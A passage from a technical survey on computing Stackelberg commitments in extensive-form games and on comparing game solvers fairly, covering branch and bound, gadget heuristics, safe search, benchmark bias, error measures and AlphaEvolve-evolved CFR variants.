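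- At every information set, following the recommendation gives the follower at least as much as any other action, including any later deviations that this action makes possible.

The program can grow with the square of the tree's size, whereas the MILP grows linearly. In games with chance, the plan could let the leader react to chance moves that the leader cannot see, so Čermák and colleagues add constraints that keep the leader's behaviour the same regardless of those moves. The optimum is still an upper bound on the value of ordinary commitment.

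### Removing the inconsistent recommendations

A solution of the relaxed problem is an ordinary commitment if it never recommends two different actions at the same information set. Otherwise, the algorithm searches for one by branch and bound:

1. Solve the linear program and list the information sets with more than one recommended action.
2. If there are none, record the solution as a candidate.
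3. Otherwise, take the listed set nearest the root and create one subproblem for each of its actions. In each subproblem, the leader may recommend only that action there.
4. Continue with the subproblem that has the highest upper bound. Stop when this bound is below the value of the best candidate, or when no subproblems remain.

Solving the example takes three linear programs. The first gives a value of 1.5, but its solution is inconsistent because it recommends both Left and Right. Allowing only Right gives 1, and allowing only Left gives 0. Both of these solutions are consistent, so the best commitment is worth 1.

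Instead of creating subproblems, a solver can add zero-one variables at the inconsistent information sets and solve the result as a small MILP. Čermák and colleagues tested both approaches against the 2015 MILP on 844 random games with 300,000 to 3 million follower plans:

| | 2015 MILP | Subproblems | Zero-one variables at all inconsistent sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved within 1 second | 2 | 583 | 529 |
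| Solved in 1 to 30 seconds | 149 | 245 | 310 |
| Took longer | 693 | 16 | 5 |
| Longest time | 2.5 hours | 773 s | 57 s |

Creating subproblems is fastest when the relaxed solution is almost consistent, but it can require solving many linear programs when it isn't. Adding variables at all the inconsistent sets at once avoids the worst cases.

On the six-turn search game, the improvement was only about fourfold, from 42,261 seconds to between 10,790 and 11,997. The patrols have many sequences in this game and the evader has few, so the 2015 MILP needs few zero-one variables, while the correlation plan has to pair each of the evader's sequences with many patrol sequences.

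### Why reduced costs rebuild the whole game

Solving only part of the tree is attractive because the correlation plan is so large. The usual approach is to start with a few leader sequences and add others by reduced cost, as in one-shot security games. Černý and colleagues tried this, but the program often grew almost as large as the original.

In their example, the initial restricted game already contains an optimal commitment, worth 1 to the leader, and no leaf in the full game gives the leader more. One whole branch yields at most 0.5. The algorithm nevertheless adds every sequence in the game within two rounds.

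This happens because payoffs in a tree occur only at leaves, and many of the constraints that would count against a new sequence belong to parts of the tree not yet in the program. These constraints have no dual values yet, so a leaf with any positive payoff may look like an improvement. Adding only the sequences with the highest reduced costs gave similar results, as did starting from the leaf with the highest payoff for the leader or from an equilibrium of a related zero-sum game.

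### Standing in for an unexplored subtree

Černý and colleagues instead attach an estimate to every unexplored part of the tree. The zero-sum double oracle algorithm also does this, using a single number per temporary leaf. A single number is not enough here because the leader might use the same subtree to reward the follower in one commitment and punish the follower in another.

Černý and colleagues replace the subtree below a leader node with a gadget, a single leader decision among some of the subtree's outcomes. These are the corners of the upper boundary of all the subtree's outcomes, plotted by the two players' payoffs. If the leaves of a subtree are worth (4, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) to the leader and follower, the gadget omits (1, 1), because an even mix of the other two also gives the follower 1 but gives the leader 2. They call the selected outcomes Pareto-optimal, which is not quite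 accurate, because the boundary can include an outcome that is bad for both players, and the leader may need it as a threat.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Build the tree from the root down to the first leader node on each branch, and put a gadget at each of these nodes.
2. Solve the linear program with recommendations on this small game.
3. If the solution gives no gadget outcome positive probability, stop.
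4. Otherwise, expand each gadget whose outcomes the solution uses. Replace it with the real tree down to the next leader nodes, and put new gadgets there.
5. Expand further gadgets where necessary, so that each of the follower's information sets is either completely inside the small game or completely outside it. Return to step 2.

A gadget lets the leader choose any outcome in the subtree, regardless of what the follower would do there, so the small game's value is never below the full game's. When the algorithm stops, its solution uses no gadgets and is available in the full game, so it is optimal there. Branch and bound then runs on the small game to find an ordinary commitment, checking after each new restriction whether more gadgets need expanding.

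### What the heuristic gives up

The exact version still expands too much of the tree, so the experiments cover only a heuristic version with three shortcuts.

The most serious shortcut is to omit step 5. In one example, the leader chooses between two branches that the follower cannot tell apart. The best commitment mixes the branches equally, which makes the follower indifferent and gives the leader 5. The heuristic expands only the more attractive branch. In the expanded part of the game, the follower's information set then contains nothing from the other branch, so the program does not find the mixed commitment and stops with one worth 1.

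Another shortcut removes a gadget's corners if they lie close to the line between their neighbours. This keeps gadgets small in subtrees with many different outcomes. The last shortcut subtracts a fraction ε of the leader's largest payoff from the leader's payoffs in all gadgets. Gadgets overestimate what the leader can achieve, and this penalty makes the program less likely to use them. With the penalty, however, the small game's value may no longer be an upper bound.

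Černý and colleagues tested the heuristic on Flip It, a game in which a defender (the leader) and an attacker compete for control of a network's computers. Each game had five rounds and about 11 million nodes. The tests used three networks, 140 games in total, and two versions of the rules: players either learn their scores after every round or learn nothing. The table gives the median difference from the optimal value.

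| Network and information | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, scores visible | 0% | 0% | 3.23% |
| A, no information | 0% | 0.72% | 2.55% |
| B, scores visible | 0% | 0% | 2.48% |
| B, no information | 0% | 0.67% | 2.86% |
| C, scores visible | 0% | 0.03% | 6.38% |
| C, no information | 0% | 0.89% | 1.75% |

The heuristic could find the exact value with a linear program 8 percent as large as the full one. With the largest penalty, the program for network C shrank to 2.8 percent of the full size when scores were visible, but this led to the 6.38 percent difference. Without information, it shrank to 3.3 percent.

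Running time did not fall in proportion to the size of the linear program. On network C without information, the final program was less than 4 percent of full size, but the speedup was modest. The large information sets in this game produce gadgets with many similar outcomes, so the algorithm expanded only a few gadgets at a time and had to solve many linear programs.

Flip It is a demanding test because almost every follower plan is a best response to some leader strategy, so few can be ignored. But the percentages compare the value that the heuristic computes with the true optimum. If the heuristic has missed a good reply, the leader could earn less than the computed value against a follower who responds optimally in the full game. A user can check for this by computing the follower's best response to the final commitment in the full tree.

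### Sampling the follower's plans

*Double-Oracle Sampling Method for Stackelberg Equilibrium Approximation in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Karwowski and Mańdziuk, 2020) presents O2UCT, a method that uses no linear programs. O2UCT repeatedly picks a follower plan and looks for a good leader strategy that makes this plan a best response. It chooses the plans by Monte Carlo tree search, with more attempts in regions that have given the leader high payoffs.

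O2UCT finds the leader's strategy for a chosen follower plan by repeatedly adjusting the leader's probabilities. If another plan earns the follower more, it shifts probability towards actions that favour the chosen plan. Otherwise, it shifts probability towards actions that earn the leader more. This process uses sampling to approximate solving one linear program per follower plan.

Karwowski and Mańdziuk compared O2UCT with the 2015 MILP, the correlated method and two settings of the gadget heuristic. Two of their three sets of games model a guard and an intruder in a warehouse, and the third consists of search games. They limited every run to 200 hours and gave O2UCT 8 GB of memory and the other methods 256 GB.

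| Number of nodes, to the nearest power of ten | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 10⁶, search games | O2UCT was the slowest method |
| 10⁷, search games | O2UCT finished every run, the gadget heuristic failed on at least 40 percent and the exact methods on all |
| 10⁷, warehouse games | O2UCT solved all, the exact methods almost none |
| 10⁸, warehouse games | O2UCT solved all, the gadget heuristic none |

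On games that the exact methods could solve, O2UCT's average payoff was close to the optimum. Both settings of the gadget heuristic were visibly further from it, especially on larger games. Unlike the Flip It figures, these payoffs assume a follower who responds optimally in the full game. For the largest games there is no exact solution to compare with, so the tables show that O2UCT finishes on them but not how good its commitments are.

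O2UCT does some unnecessary work. It stores 50 follower plans that have beaten the chosen one before, but if none of them does so again, it checks every plan in the game. With perfect recall, a single pass through the tree would find a best response.

### How opposed the payoffs are

In a commitment problem, the players' interests can range from pure conflict to pure common interest. Researchers measure this by the correlation between the two players' payoffs, which is −1 in a zero-sum game. On random games with 4,000 follower plans, the 2015 MILP took 410 milliseconds at a correlation of −0.8, 225 at −0.5 and 193 at −0.2. The games closest to zero-sum took the longest to solve, although an exactly zero-sum game needs only a linear program.

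The results differ in the warehouse games. Among games with around 10⁷ nodes, the faster setting of the gadget heuristic solved 23 in the set with an average correlation of −0.82, but only 13 in the set with −0.57. The sets also differ in their payoff ranges, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of correlation. Čermák and colleagues used −0.5 for all their random games, and Černý and colleagues do not report the correlation in Flip It. A speedup measured in any of these experiments may not carry over to a game with a different degree of conflict.

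### Improving a rough commitment during play

A leader can refine its strategy during play instead of solving the whole game in advance. In the method from *Safe Search for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Ling and Brown, 2021), the leader starts with a rough commitment, called a blueprint, and computes a better strategy for each subgame when play reaches it. A subgame here is a part of the tree that play cannot leave once it enters and that contains either all or none of each information set.

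The danger is that the follower anticipates the improvement. Suppose chance leads to one of two situations with equal probability, and in each the follower can enter a subgame or exit. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Exit | Subgame under the blueprint | Subgame after careless improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Situation B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Under the blueprint, the follower enters in A and exits in B, so the leader averages 1.5. The new strategies give the leader 1 more in each subgame. But if the follower expects these strategies, it exits in A and enters in B, and the leader's average drops to 0.5.

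Safe search prevents this by bounding the follower's payoff in each subgame. The subgame must still be worth at least 0 to the follower in A and at most 2 in B. To find these bounds in general, the algorithm computes the follower's best response to the blueprint and how far each subgame's value could change without altering that response. If a decision depends on several subgames, the algorithm divides the allowed change among them. It then solves a MILP for the current subgame with the bounds as extra constraints. The leader's expected payoff can never fall below that of the blueprint.

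Ling and Brown compared safe search with the 2015 MILP, which they ran on the full game and also started from the blueprint. Their versions of Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em are not zero-sum, because the prize in Goofspiel is discarded when bids tie and the house in Leduc hold'em keeps a tenth of the winnings. The table gives the leader's payoff.

| Game | Blueprint | Safe search | MILP on the full game |
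|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage game, 10 second-stage games of size 10 by 10 | 1.168 | 1.618 | 1.619 |
| Two-stage game, 100 second-stage games of size 100 by 100 | 1.173 | 1.670 | 1.313 |
| Goofspiel, 5 prizes | 5.03 | 5.29 | 5.03 after 10,000 s, 5.65 after 18,000 s |
| Leduc hold'em, smallest version | −0.174 | −0.169 | −0.134 |
| Leduc hold'em, second largest version | −0.183 | −0.178 | −0.183 |

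Safe search had at most 100 seconds per subgame in the two-stage games and Goofspiel, and 200 seconds in Leduc. On five-prize Goofspiel it used less than 5 GB of memory, while the full MILP used more than 50 GB. On the largest version of Leduc, the solver could not build the full MILP within three hours.

The full MILP did better than safe search where it had enough time, because safe search keeps the follower's response to the blueprint unchanged. Safe search therefore cannot find a commitment that works by changing that response, and its result depends on the quality of the blueprint. Loosening the limits improved the results at first, but loosening them too much left the leader worse off in Leduc than under the blueprint.

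### Why self-play has no direct counterpart

CFR keeps regret small at every information set, but a good commitment may require large regret at some of them. Suppose the follower is deciding whether to enter the leader's market. If the follower stays out, the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 0. If the follower enters, the leader can either share the market, which gives each player 1, or start a price war, which gives each player −1. A leader who commits to responding to entry with a price war keeps the follower out and gets 2.

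In the first round of CFR, both players choose uniformly. The leader's counterfactual regret is 1/2 for sharing and −1/2 for the price war, so the leader always shares in the next round. The follower then learns to enter, and play settles at a payoff of 1 each. As in the one-shot example, CFR computes the leader's regret with the follower's play held fixed, so the regret includes the loss from a price war after entry but not the gain from deterring entry.

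For the same reason, a solver cannot work backwards by finding the best commitment in each subgame separately. Ling and Brown point out that the leader may need to threaten an action in a later stage that would be a bad choice if that stage were the whole game.

Regret minimization can still help compute a commitment. The relaxed problem with recommendations is a linear program, so first-order methods such as PDHG can solve it approximately. Branch and bound must then allow for the error before it discards a subproblem, since a bound that is slightly too low could eliminate the best commitment. Self-play can also provide the blueprint for safe search. Ling and Brown's blueprints for Goofspiel and Leduc are equilibria of zero-sum versions of the games. CFR can compute such equilibria when the zero-sum version is too large for a linear program.

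## Testing solvers against each other without being misled

Published comparisons of solvers often contradict each other, usually because they use different games, measure error differently or count different kinds of computational work. Researchers should settle all three before looking at results, and readers should check those choices.

### Random payoffs are not a neutral choice

Filling a payoff table with random numbers produces an unusual sort of game, so it may not be a neutral way to compare solvers. For *Run the GAMUT*, Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues searched several hundred books and papers and identified 122 kinds of game that researchers had found interesting. Payoffs drawn independently from a uniform distribution have probability zero of producing a game of any of these kinds, because each kind requires exact relations between payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example,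 the payoffs must stay the same when the players swap roles, so each payoff to one player must exactly equal a payoff to the other.

GAMUT, a program by Nudelman and colleagues, has 35 game generators, and Gambit's *Generating games with GAMUT* explains how to call them from Python. Nudelman and colleagues ran the Lemke–Howson algorithm on 100 two-player games of each of 22 kinds, all with the same number of actions. Running times still varied widely between kinds, and times on random games were sometimes a bad guide to times on other games.

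They also compared two solvers on six-player games. The first was faster on 67 percent of the games but ran out of time on 24.7 percent. The second was faster on 25 percent and ran out of time on 36.5 percent. Running both side by side would have failed on only about 8 percent, which readers couldn't learn from a comparison that reports only which solver did better on average.

Using a library of named games also introduces bias. *An empirical study of finding approximate equilibria in bimatrix games* (Fearnley, Igwe and Savani, 2015) points out that nearly all of GAMUT's games have equilibria in pure strategies. Support enumeration finds these immediately because it tries small supports first, which is why an earlier study had concluded that it usually beats Lemke–Howson. Fearnley and colleagues added games that generally have no pure equilibrium. In one of them, the ranking game, each player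 chooses an effort level and the higher score wins a prize, but effort reduces a player's payoff. The equilibria of this game have medium-sized supports, so support enumeration was impractical, while the number of steps Lemke–Howson needed grew only linearly.

### Changing one feature at a time

We learn more from a comparison if its games differ in only one feature. It is rarely possible to isolate a feature perfectly, so it helps to list what else changes. The Goofspiel and Liar's Dice sizes below come from *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026).

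| Feature | A way to vary it | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | Draw the two players' payoffs with a correlation anywhere from −1 (zero-sum) to 1 (identical interests) | The chance that a pure equilibrium exists |
| Support size | Add games whose equilibria all use half of each player's actions | The pattern of payoffs |
| Hidden information | Play Goofspiel with the bids shown or concealed after each round | With five cards, concealment cuts the information sets from 347,810 to 236,450 |
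| Size | Play Liar's Dice with four, five or six sides | The number of possible bids, and with it the depth of the tree |

In earlier poker experiments, allowing more raises and allowing more bet sizes both enlarged the game, but double oracle performed well only with the extra raises.

Rankings can reverse even between two small poker games, so testing on only one game can be misleading. *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (2026) compares several update rules with ordinary alternating updates after 10,000 rounds. The exploitability of one predictive rule was 14 times lower than that of alternating updates on Kuhn poker, but 32 times higher on Leduc hold'em and almost 4 times higher on Liar's Dice.

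*Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (2026) studies methods that shrink poker by merging similar hands, and it uses a good set of test games. The first is an ordinary hold'em endgame, where a hand's strength is a single number. The second uses two boards, so a hand can be strong on one and weak on the other. The third is a random game without any card structure. A method that depends on hand strength should get worse from one game to the next, and the experiment can detect that decline.

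### What the usual test games leave out

For sequential games, most researchers take their test games from the OpenSpiel library. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calls three of its games canonical: Kuhn poker with 12 information sets, Leduc hold'em with 936, and Liar's Dice with 24,576. Rudolph and colleagues list 24 earlier papers on deep reinforcement learning for games with hidden information, and 21 of them used Leduc. These papers reported exact exploitability only for games with no more information sets than six-sided Liar's Dice.

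The main reason for testing on small card and dice games is that few libraries could compute an exact best response in anything larger, but this choice biases the results. In these games, nearly everything hidden comes from the initial deal or roll, and the betting or bidding is public. They contain no long pursuits, and no patrol schedules with a huge number of possible combinations. A method designed to avoid storing most of the game has little advantage when the whole game has only 936 information sets.

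Small games also test a different skill in neural network methods than large games do. Rudolph and colleagues argue that a network visits each information set of Leduc many times, so success depends on learning nearly exact probabilities, whereas in a large game it has to play reasonably in situations it has never seen.

A game's name is not enough to identify it either. With one die per player, Liar's Dice with *d* sides has *d* · 2²ᵈ information sets. Zhang and colleagues tested Global PSRO, their method of choosing among candidate best responses, on the three-sided version, which has 192 information sets. The six-sided version has 128 times as many. A report should therefore give every game's parameters and its number of information sets, leaves and nonzero payoffs.

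### Fixing the error measure

The Nash gap is twice the exploitability, so confusing them makes results wrong by a factor of two. Uniform random play can be used to check which one the code computes. *BluffJAX* (2026) reports that its exploitability is 0.4583 in Kuhn poker and 2.3736 in Leduc hold'em. Code that returns about 0.917 for Kuhn is computing the Nash gap.

Rescaling payoffs can make a hard game look easy for approximate methods. Fearnley and colleagues left out a well-known family of games on which Lemke–Howson takes exponentially many steps. These games contain a few enormous payoffs, so after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, almost all the others are close to 0. In the 30-by-30 game, a pair of pure strategies is then within 1.63 × 10⁻¹⁰ of an equilibrium. The game remains hard for Lemke–Howson, but any approximate method would appear to solve it very well. Fearnley and colleagues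 also checked all their solutions with separate programs in exact arithmetic, so a solver's rounding errors could not improve its score.

Averaging over games raises a similar problem. Suppose a solver has an error of 0.1 on one game and 0.0001 on another. Halving the larger error lowers the average by 0.025, while eliminating the smaller one lowers it by only 0.00005. If we average the logarithms instead, reducing either error by the same factor lowers the average by the same amount, but a single game on which the error falls to 10⁻¹² can dominate. Printing the result for every game is safest.

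Matches between the solvers' strategies cannot replace any of these measures. Strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the ranking depends on which strategies are included.

### Counting all the work

Comparing solvers by iteration count is fair only if their iterations do the same work. Rudolph and colleagues timed best-response computations in Liar's Dice with two four-sided dice per player. On the same machine, a computation took 527 seconds with OpenSpiel's general code and 0.45 seconds with their own code, which was written for this kind of game. A double oracle run that needs 100 such computations would spend almost 15 hours on them with the general code and 45 seconds with the specialized code. Its iteration count would be the same in both cases, and so would the running time of a CFR solver it is compared with.

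A comparison should therefore use general code for both solvers or specialized code for both. If that is impossible, researchers should state how much the specialization helps, as Zhang and Sandholm did for their poker-specific CFR code.

Setup can take longer than solving, so it helps to report the two times separately. Fearnley and colleagues left out the time to read a game from its file, and the 2014 double oracle experiments left out the time CFR needed to build the tree. Someone who solves a game once has to wait for all of the setup as well as the solving, including any factoring of the payoff matrix and any training of a learned component, while someone who solves similar games every day can spread some of the setup over many runs.

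The report should give peak memory as well as running time. Whether a solver runs out of memory depends on the memory limit and on how the game is stored, so the report should state both. The solvers should also run on the same hardware. If one method runs on a GPU and the other on a single processor thread, the result combines the effects of the algorithm and the machine. Running the faster method again on the slower hardware separates the two.

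Old or weak baselines cause a subtler error. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) describes an exact method for three-player Kuhn poker whose first implementation failed on the four-card game. An improved implementation solved that game in 1.1 seconds but could not solve the five-card game in eight hours. Anyone who cited the first failure as evidence against the method would have blamed it for a fault in the code. Similarly, a solver that beats SciPy's linear programming solver may still lose to Gurobi, and one that beats the original CFR may still lose to its successors.

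It is worth checking whether someone else's implementation has been validated before using it as a baseline. OpenSpiel's *Available algorithms* marks each algorithm as thoroughly tested, lightly tested or known to have problems.

### Reporting the whole curve

The choice of target precision can determine which solver wins. On the larger random matrix games tested by Yang and colleagues, self-play won at moderate precision and lost at very high precision. Reporting results at only one of these precisions would have been accurate but misleading. Plotting each solver's error against time shows where the curves cross, and plotting it against iterations as well helps to separate a better algorithm from faster code.

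Convergence curves should end at the last measurement, because extrapolated running times are unreliable. Suppose a solver has reached a gap of 0.03 after 1,000 seconds and the target is 0.0001. If the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*^0.5, where *T* is the running time, the solver will need almost three years. If the exponent is 0.6, it will need about five months. These two exponents are hard to tell apart on a short, noisy curve. Some solvers also speed up sharply late in a run, which makes a straight-line forecast for them far too pessimistic. The extrapolated CFR times of 2020 are estimates of this kind. If a run is too long to finish, the results should list the gap it reached by the time limit.

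### An algorithm fitted to its test games

The comparison by Li and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, shows how a solver can become tuned to the quirks of its test games. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits the best-scoring versions of a program. The model could rewrite three parts of CFR+: the update of the regret totals, the rule that turns them into the next strategy, and the weights used to average the strategies. The score was the exploitability after 1,000 rounds on four training games: three-player Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, four-card Goofspiel and five-sided Liar's Dice.

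The search produced VAD-CFR, which differs from discounted CFR in several ways:

- It tracks how large recent regrets are at each update, a quantity that Li and colleagues call volatility, and forgets old regrets faster when volatility is high.
- It multiplies positive new regrets by 1.1 and never lets a total fall below −20.
- It adds a forecast whose influence fades over the run, and raises the positive totals to the power 1.5 before turning them into probabilities.
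- It leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average altogether.

Li and colleagues then ran VAD-CFR without further changes on 14 more games. They compared it with seven strong earlier variants, including predictive CFR+ with the steep averaging schedule of Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm. They give a count for 11 games, and VAD-CFR matched or beat the best earlier results on all of them except four-player Kuhn poker.

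Eleven of the 14 games outside the training set are other versions of poker, Goofspiel or Liar's Dice, so only Colonel Blotto and two sizes of Battleship belong to families absent from that set. Three of the 18 games have more than two players, and in such games low regret does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium.

Removing parts of the algorithm is more informative than counting wins. Li and colleagues measure how each removal changes the base-10 logarithm of exploitability, averaged over the middle half of the games. Removing volatility tracking raised it by 0.842 on the training games, making exploitability about seven times as high, but by only 0.029, or about 7 percent, on the test games. The most elaborate part of the algorithm therefore helped greatly on the games used to develop it and very little on the others. The middle half of four training games is only two games, so the exact size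 of the first figure deserves little weight, but the contrast is large.

WOP-CFR, a simplified version of the full algorithm, uses fixed discounts and simple weights but keeps the fading forecast, the power of 1.5 and the late start of averaging. It outperformed the full algorithm by 0.119 on the test games, which corresponds to about 24 percent lower exploitability. If the test results helped decide what to remove, this advantage needs to be confirmed on new games.

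The code contains two further signs of fitting. VAD-CFR measures volatility relative to a fixed regret of 2 and keeps totals from falling below −20, so, unlike ordinary regret matching, it plays differently if all payoffs are multiplied by 100. The 500-round delay also suits a test of 1,000 rounds. Li and colleagues note that the language model was not told the length of the test, but selection still favored whatever worked at round 1,000. A user who stops at round 400 has no average strategy, a problem that a convergence curve would show but a single measurement at the end of the run would miss.

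The same team used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the rule that mixes policies in PSRO, the version of double oracle that normally finds responses by training. This test used exact responses instead and scored each rule by exploitability after 100 expansions. The evolved rule, SHOR-PSRO, combines regret matching with a bias toward the best single policy, and uses different settings for training new policies and for evaluating the result. It matched or beat the established rules on 8 of 11 games. The table shows the effect of changing one part at a time, where positive scores are improvements.

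| Change to SHOR-PSRO | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| Remove regret matching | −2.292 | −1.268 |
| Train new policies with the evaluation settings | −0.584 | −0.541 |
| Evaluate with the training settings | +0.224 | +0.021 |
| Remove the preference for the best single policy | −0.069 | +0.020 |
| Keep the settings constant during the run | −0.104 | +0.016 |
| Remove the bonus for diverse policies | −0.015 | +0.012 |
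| Replace everything with a short rule, PM-PSRO | −0.038 | +0.059 |

Regret matching accounts for most of the performance. The blending, the changing settings and the diversity bonus each improved results slightly on the training games but worsened them slightly on the test games. The separate evaluation settings worsened results even on the training games, so the search had not found the best rule for its own benchmark. PM-PSRO is close to plain regret matching, except that it compares each policy's payoff with the simple average over all policies rather than with the payoff of the current mixture.

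Li and colleagues also tested both rules on games with random payoffs and three to five players, with 1,000 games per setting. Both rules reached lower exploitability than every established rule in the test. Li and colleagues left out two-player games because a linear program solves those exactly. For a two-player game, that linear program is therefore the relevant comparison. It might not give the lowest exploitability at every stage, because the equilibrium of a restricted game is not always the least exploitable mixture of the policies found so far.

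The study reports no running times. This matters more for PSRO than for CFR, because the evolved evaluation rule runs about 13,000 rounds of its own inner loop by the hundredth expansion. This takes negligible time compared with training a neural network, but not compared with computing an exact best response in Kuhn poker.

### Seven thousand training runs

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that policy gradient methods had done badly in earlier comparisons because they were poorly tuned, and set out to test this. These methods train a neural network by shifting its action probabilities towards actions that have earned more. Researchers had largely dismissed them for games with hidden information, since simple self-play can cycle forever, and had built more complicated methods on double oracle, CFR and fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's average strategy so far.

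The study tested seven methods: three policy gradient methods (PPO, PPG and MMD), PSRO, the CFR-based ESCHER, the fictitious-play method NFSP, and R-NaD, which DeepMind had used for Stratego. The five games were Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million information sets. In one version of Dark Hex and of phantom tic-tac-toe, called abrupt, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn.

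To make the comparison fair, Rudolph and colleagues gave every method the same tuning effort on every game. They tried 50 random settings for each method and game, with three runs per setting and 10 million steps per run, for a total of 5,250 runs. Because the best of 50 noisy results is partly luck, they then reran the top five settings in each case, using ten new random seeds per setting, which added 1,750 runs. They measured exact exploitability throughout. The whole experiment used over 345,000 processor hours.

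None of the other four methods outperformed the policy gradient methods. ESCHER was uncompetitive on every game. PSRO did poorly on most games, though on Dark Hex some of its runs found an exact equilibrium. NFSP and R-NaD came close to the policy gradient methods in a few cases. Matches between the trained strategies gave similar results.

The entropy coefficient, which rewards a network for keeping its play random, explains much of the earlier neglect. The best values on average lay between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01. An experimenter who ran PPO with default settings would have concluded that it does not work in these games.

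Rudolph and colleagues do not consider their hypothesis proved. Four of the five games are closely related, and the researchers tested only the original PSRO out of dozens of variants. Preliminary runs suggested that all the methods were still improving at 10 million steps. The researchers tried giving PSRO 20 times as long to train each response, but this made its results worse, probably because fewer responses fit into the fixed total training time.

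The result is not evidence against double oracle with exact best responses, or against CFR that stores a strategy for every information set. Rudolph and colleagues ran several such tabular solvers on four of the same games. The table gives exploitability after 512 iterations, in games where the winner gets 1 and the loser −1.

| Game | CFR | CFR+ | Discounted CFR | Predictive CFR+ | Fictitious play |
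|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.0000004 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000002 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.030 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 | 0.0006 | 0.19 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.011 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.0019 | 0.10 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.016 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.29 |

In a check of the code, MMD's exploitability was about 0.14 on phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 on abrupt Dark Hex, measured with a trained opponent. The best tabular solver's error is more than 300 times smaller on both games.

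Dark Hex would be a poor benchmark on its own. The first player can always win without randomizing, and every tabular solver finds such a strategy. Fictitious play ranks first on this game but last by a wide margin on the other three.

The tabular solvers also processed far more states than the neural networks. Each tabular iteration covers the whole game, which has 19 to 29 billion states in these four cases, while each network saw 10 million steps. Exact best responses took 27 to 47 seconds on a 24-core processor. If a CFR iteration takes about as long, 512 of them need four to seven hours. That is practical for a game with 27 million information sets, but a game with a million times as many would need a table too large to store, so tabular solvers would not be an alternative to the neural methods.
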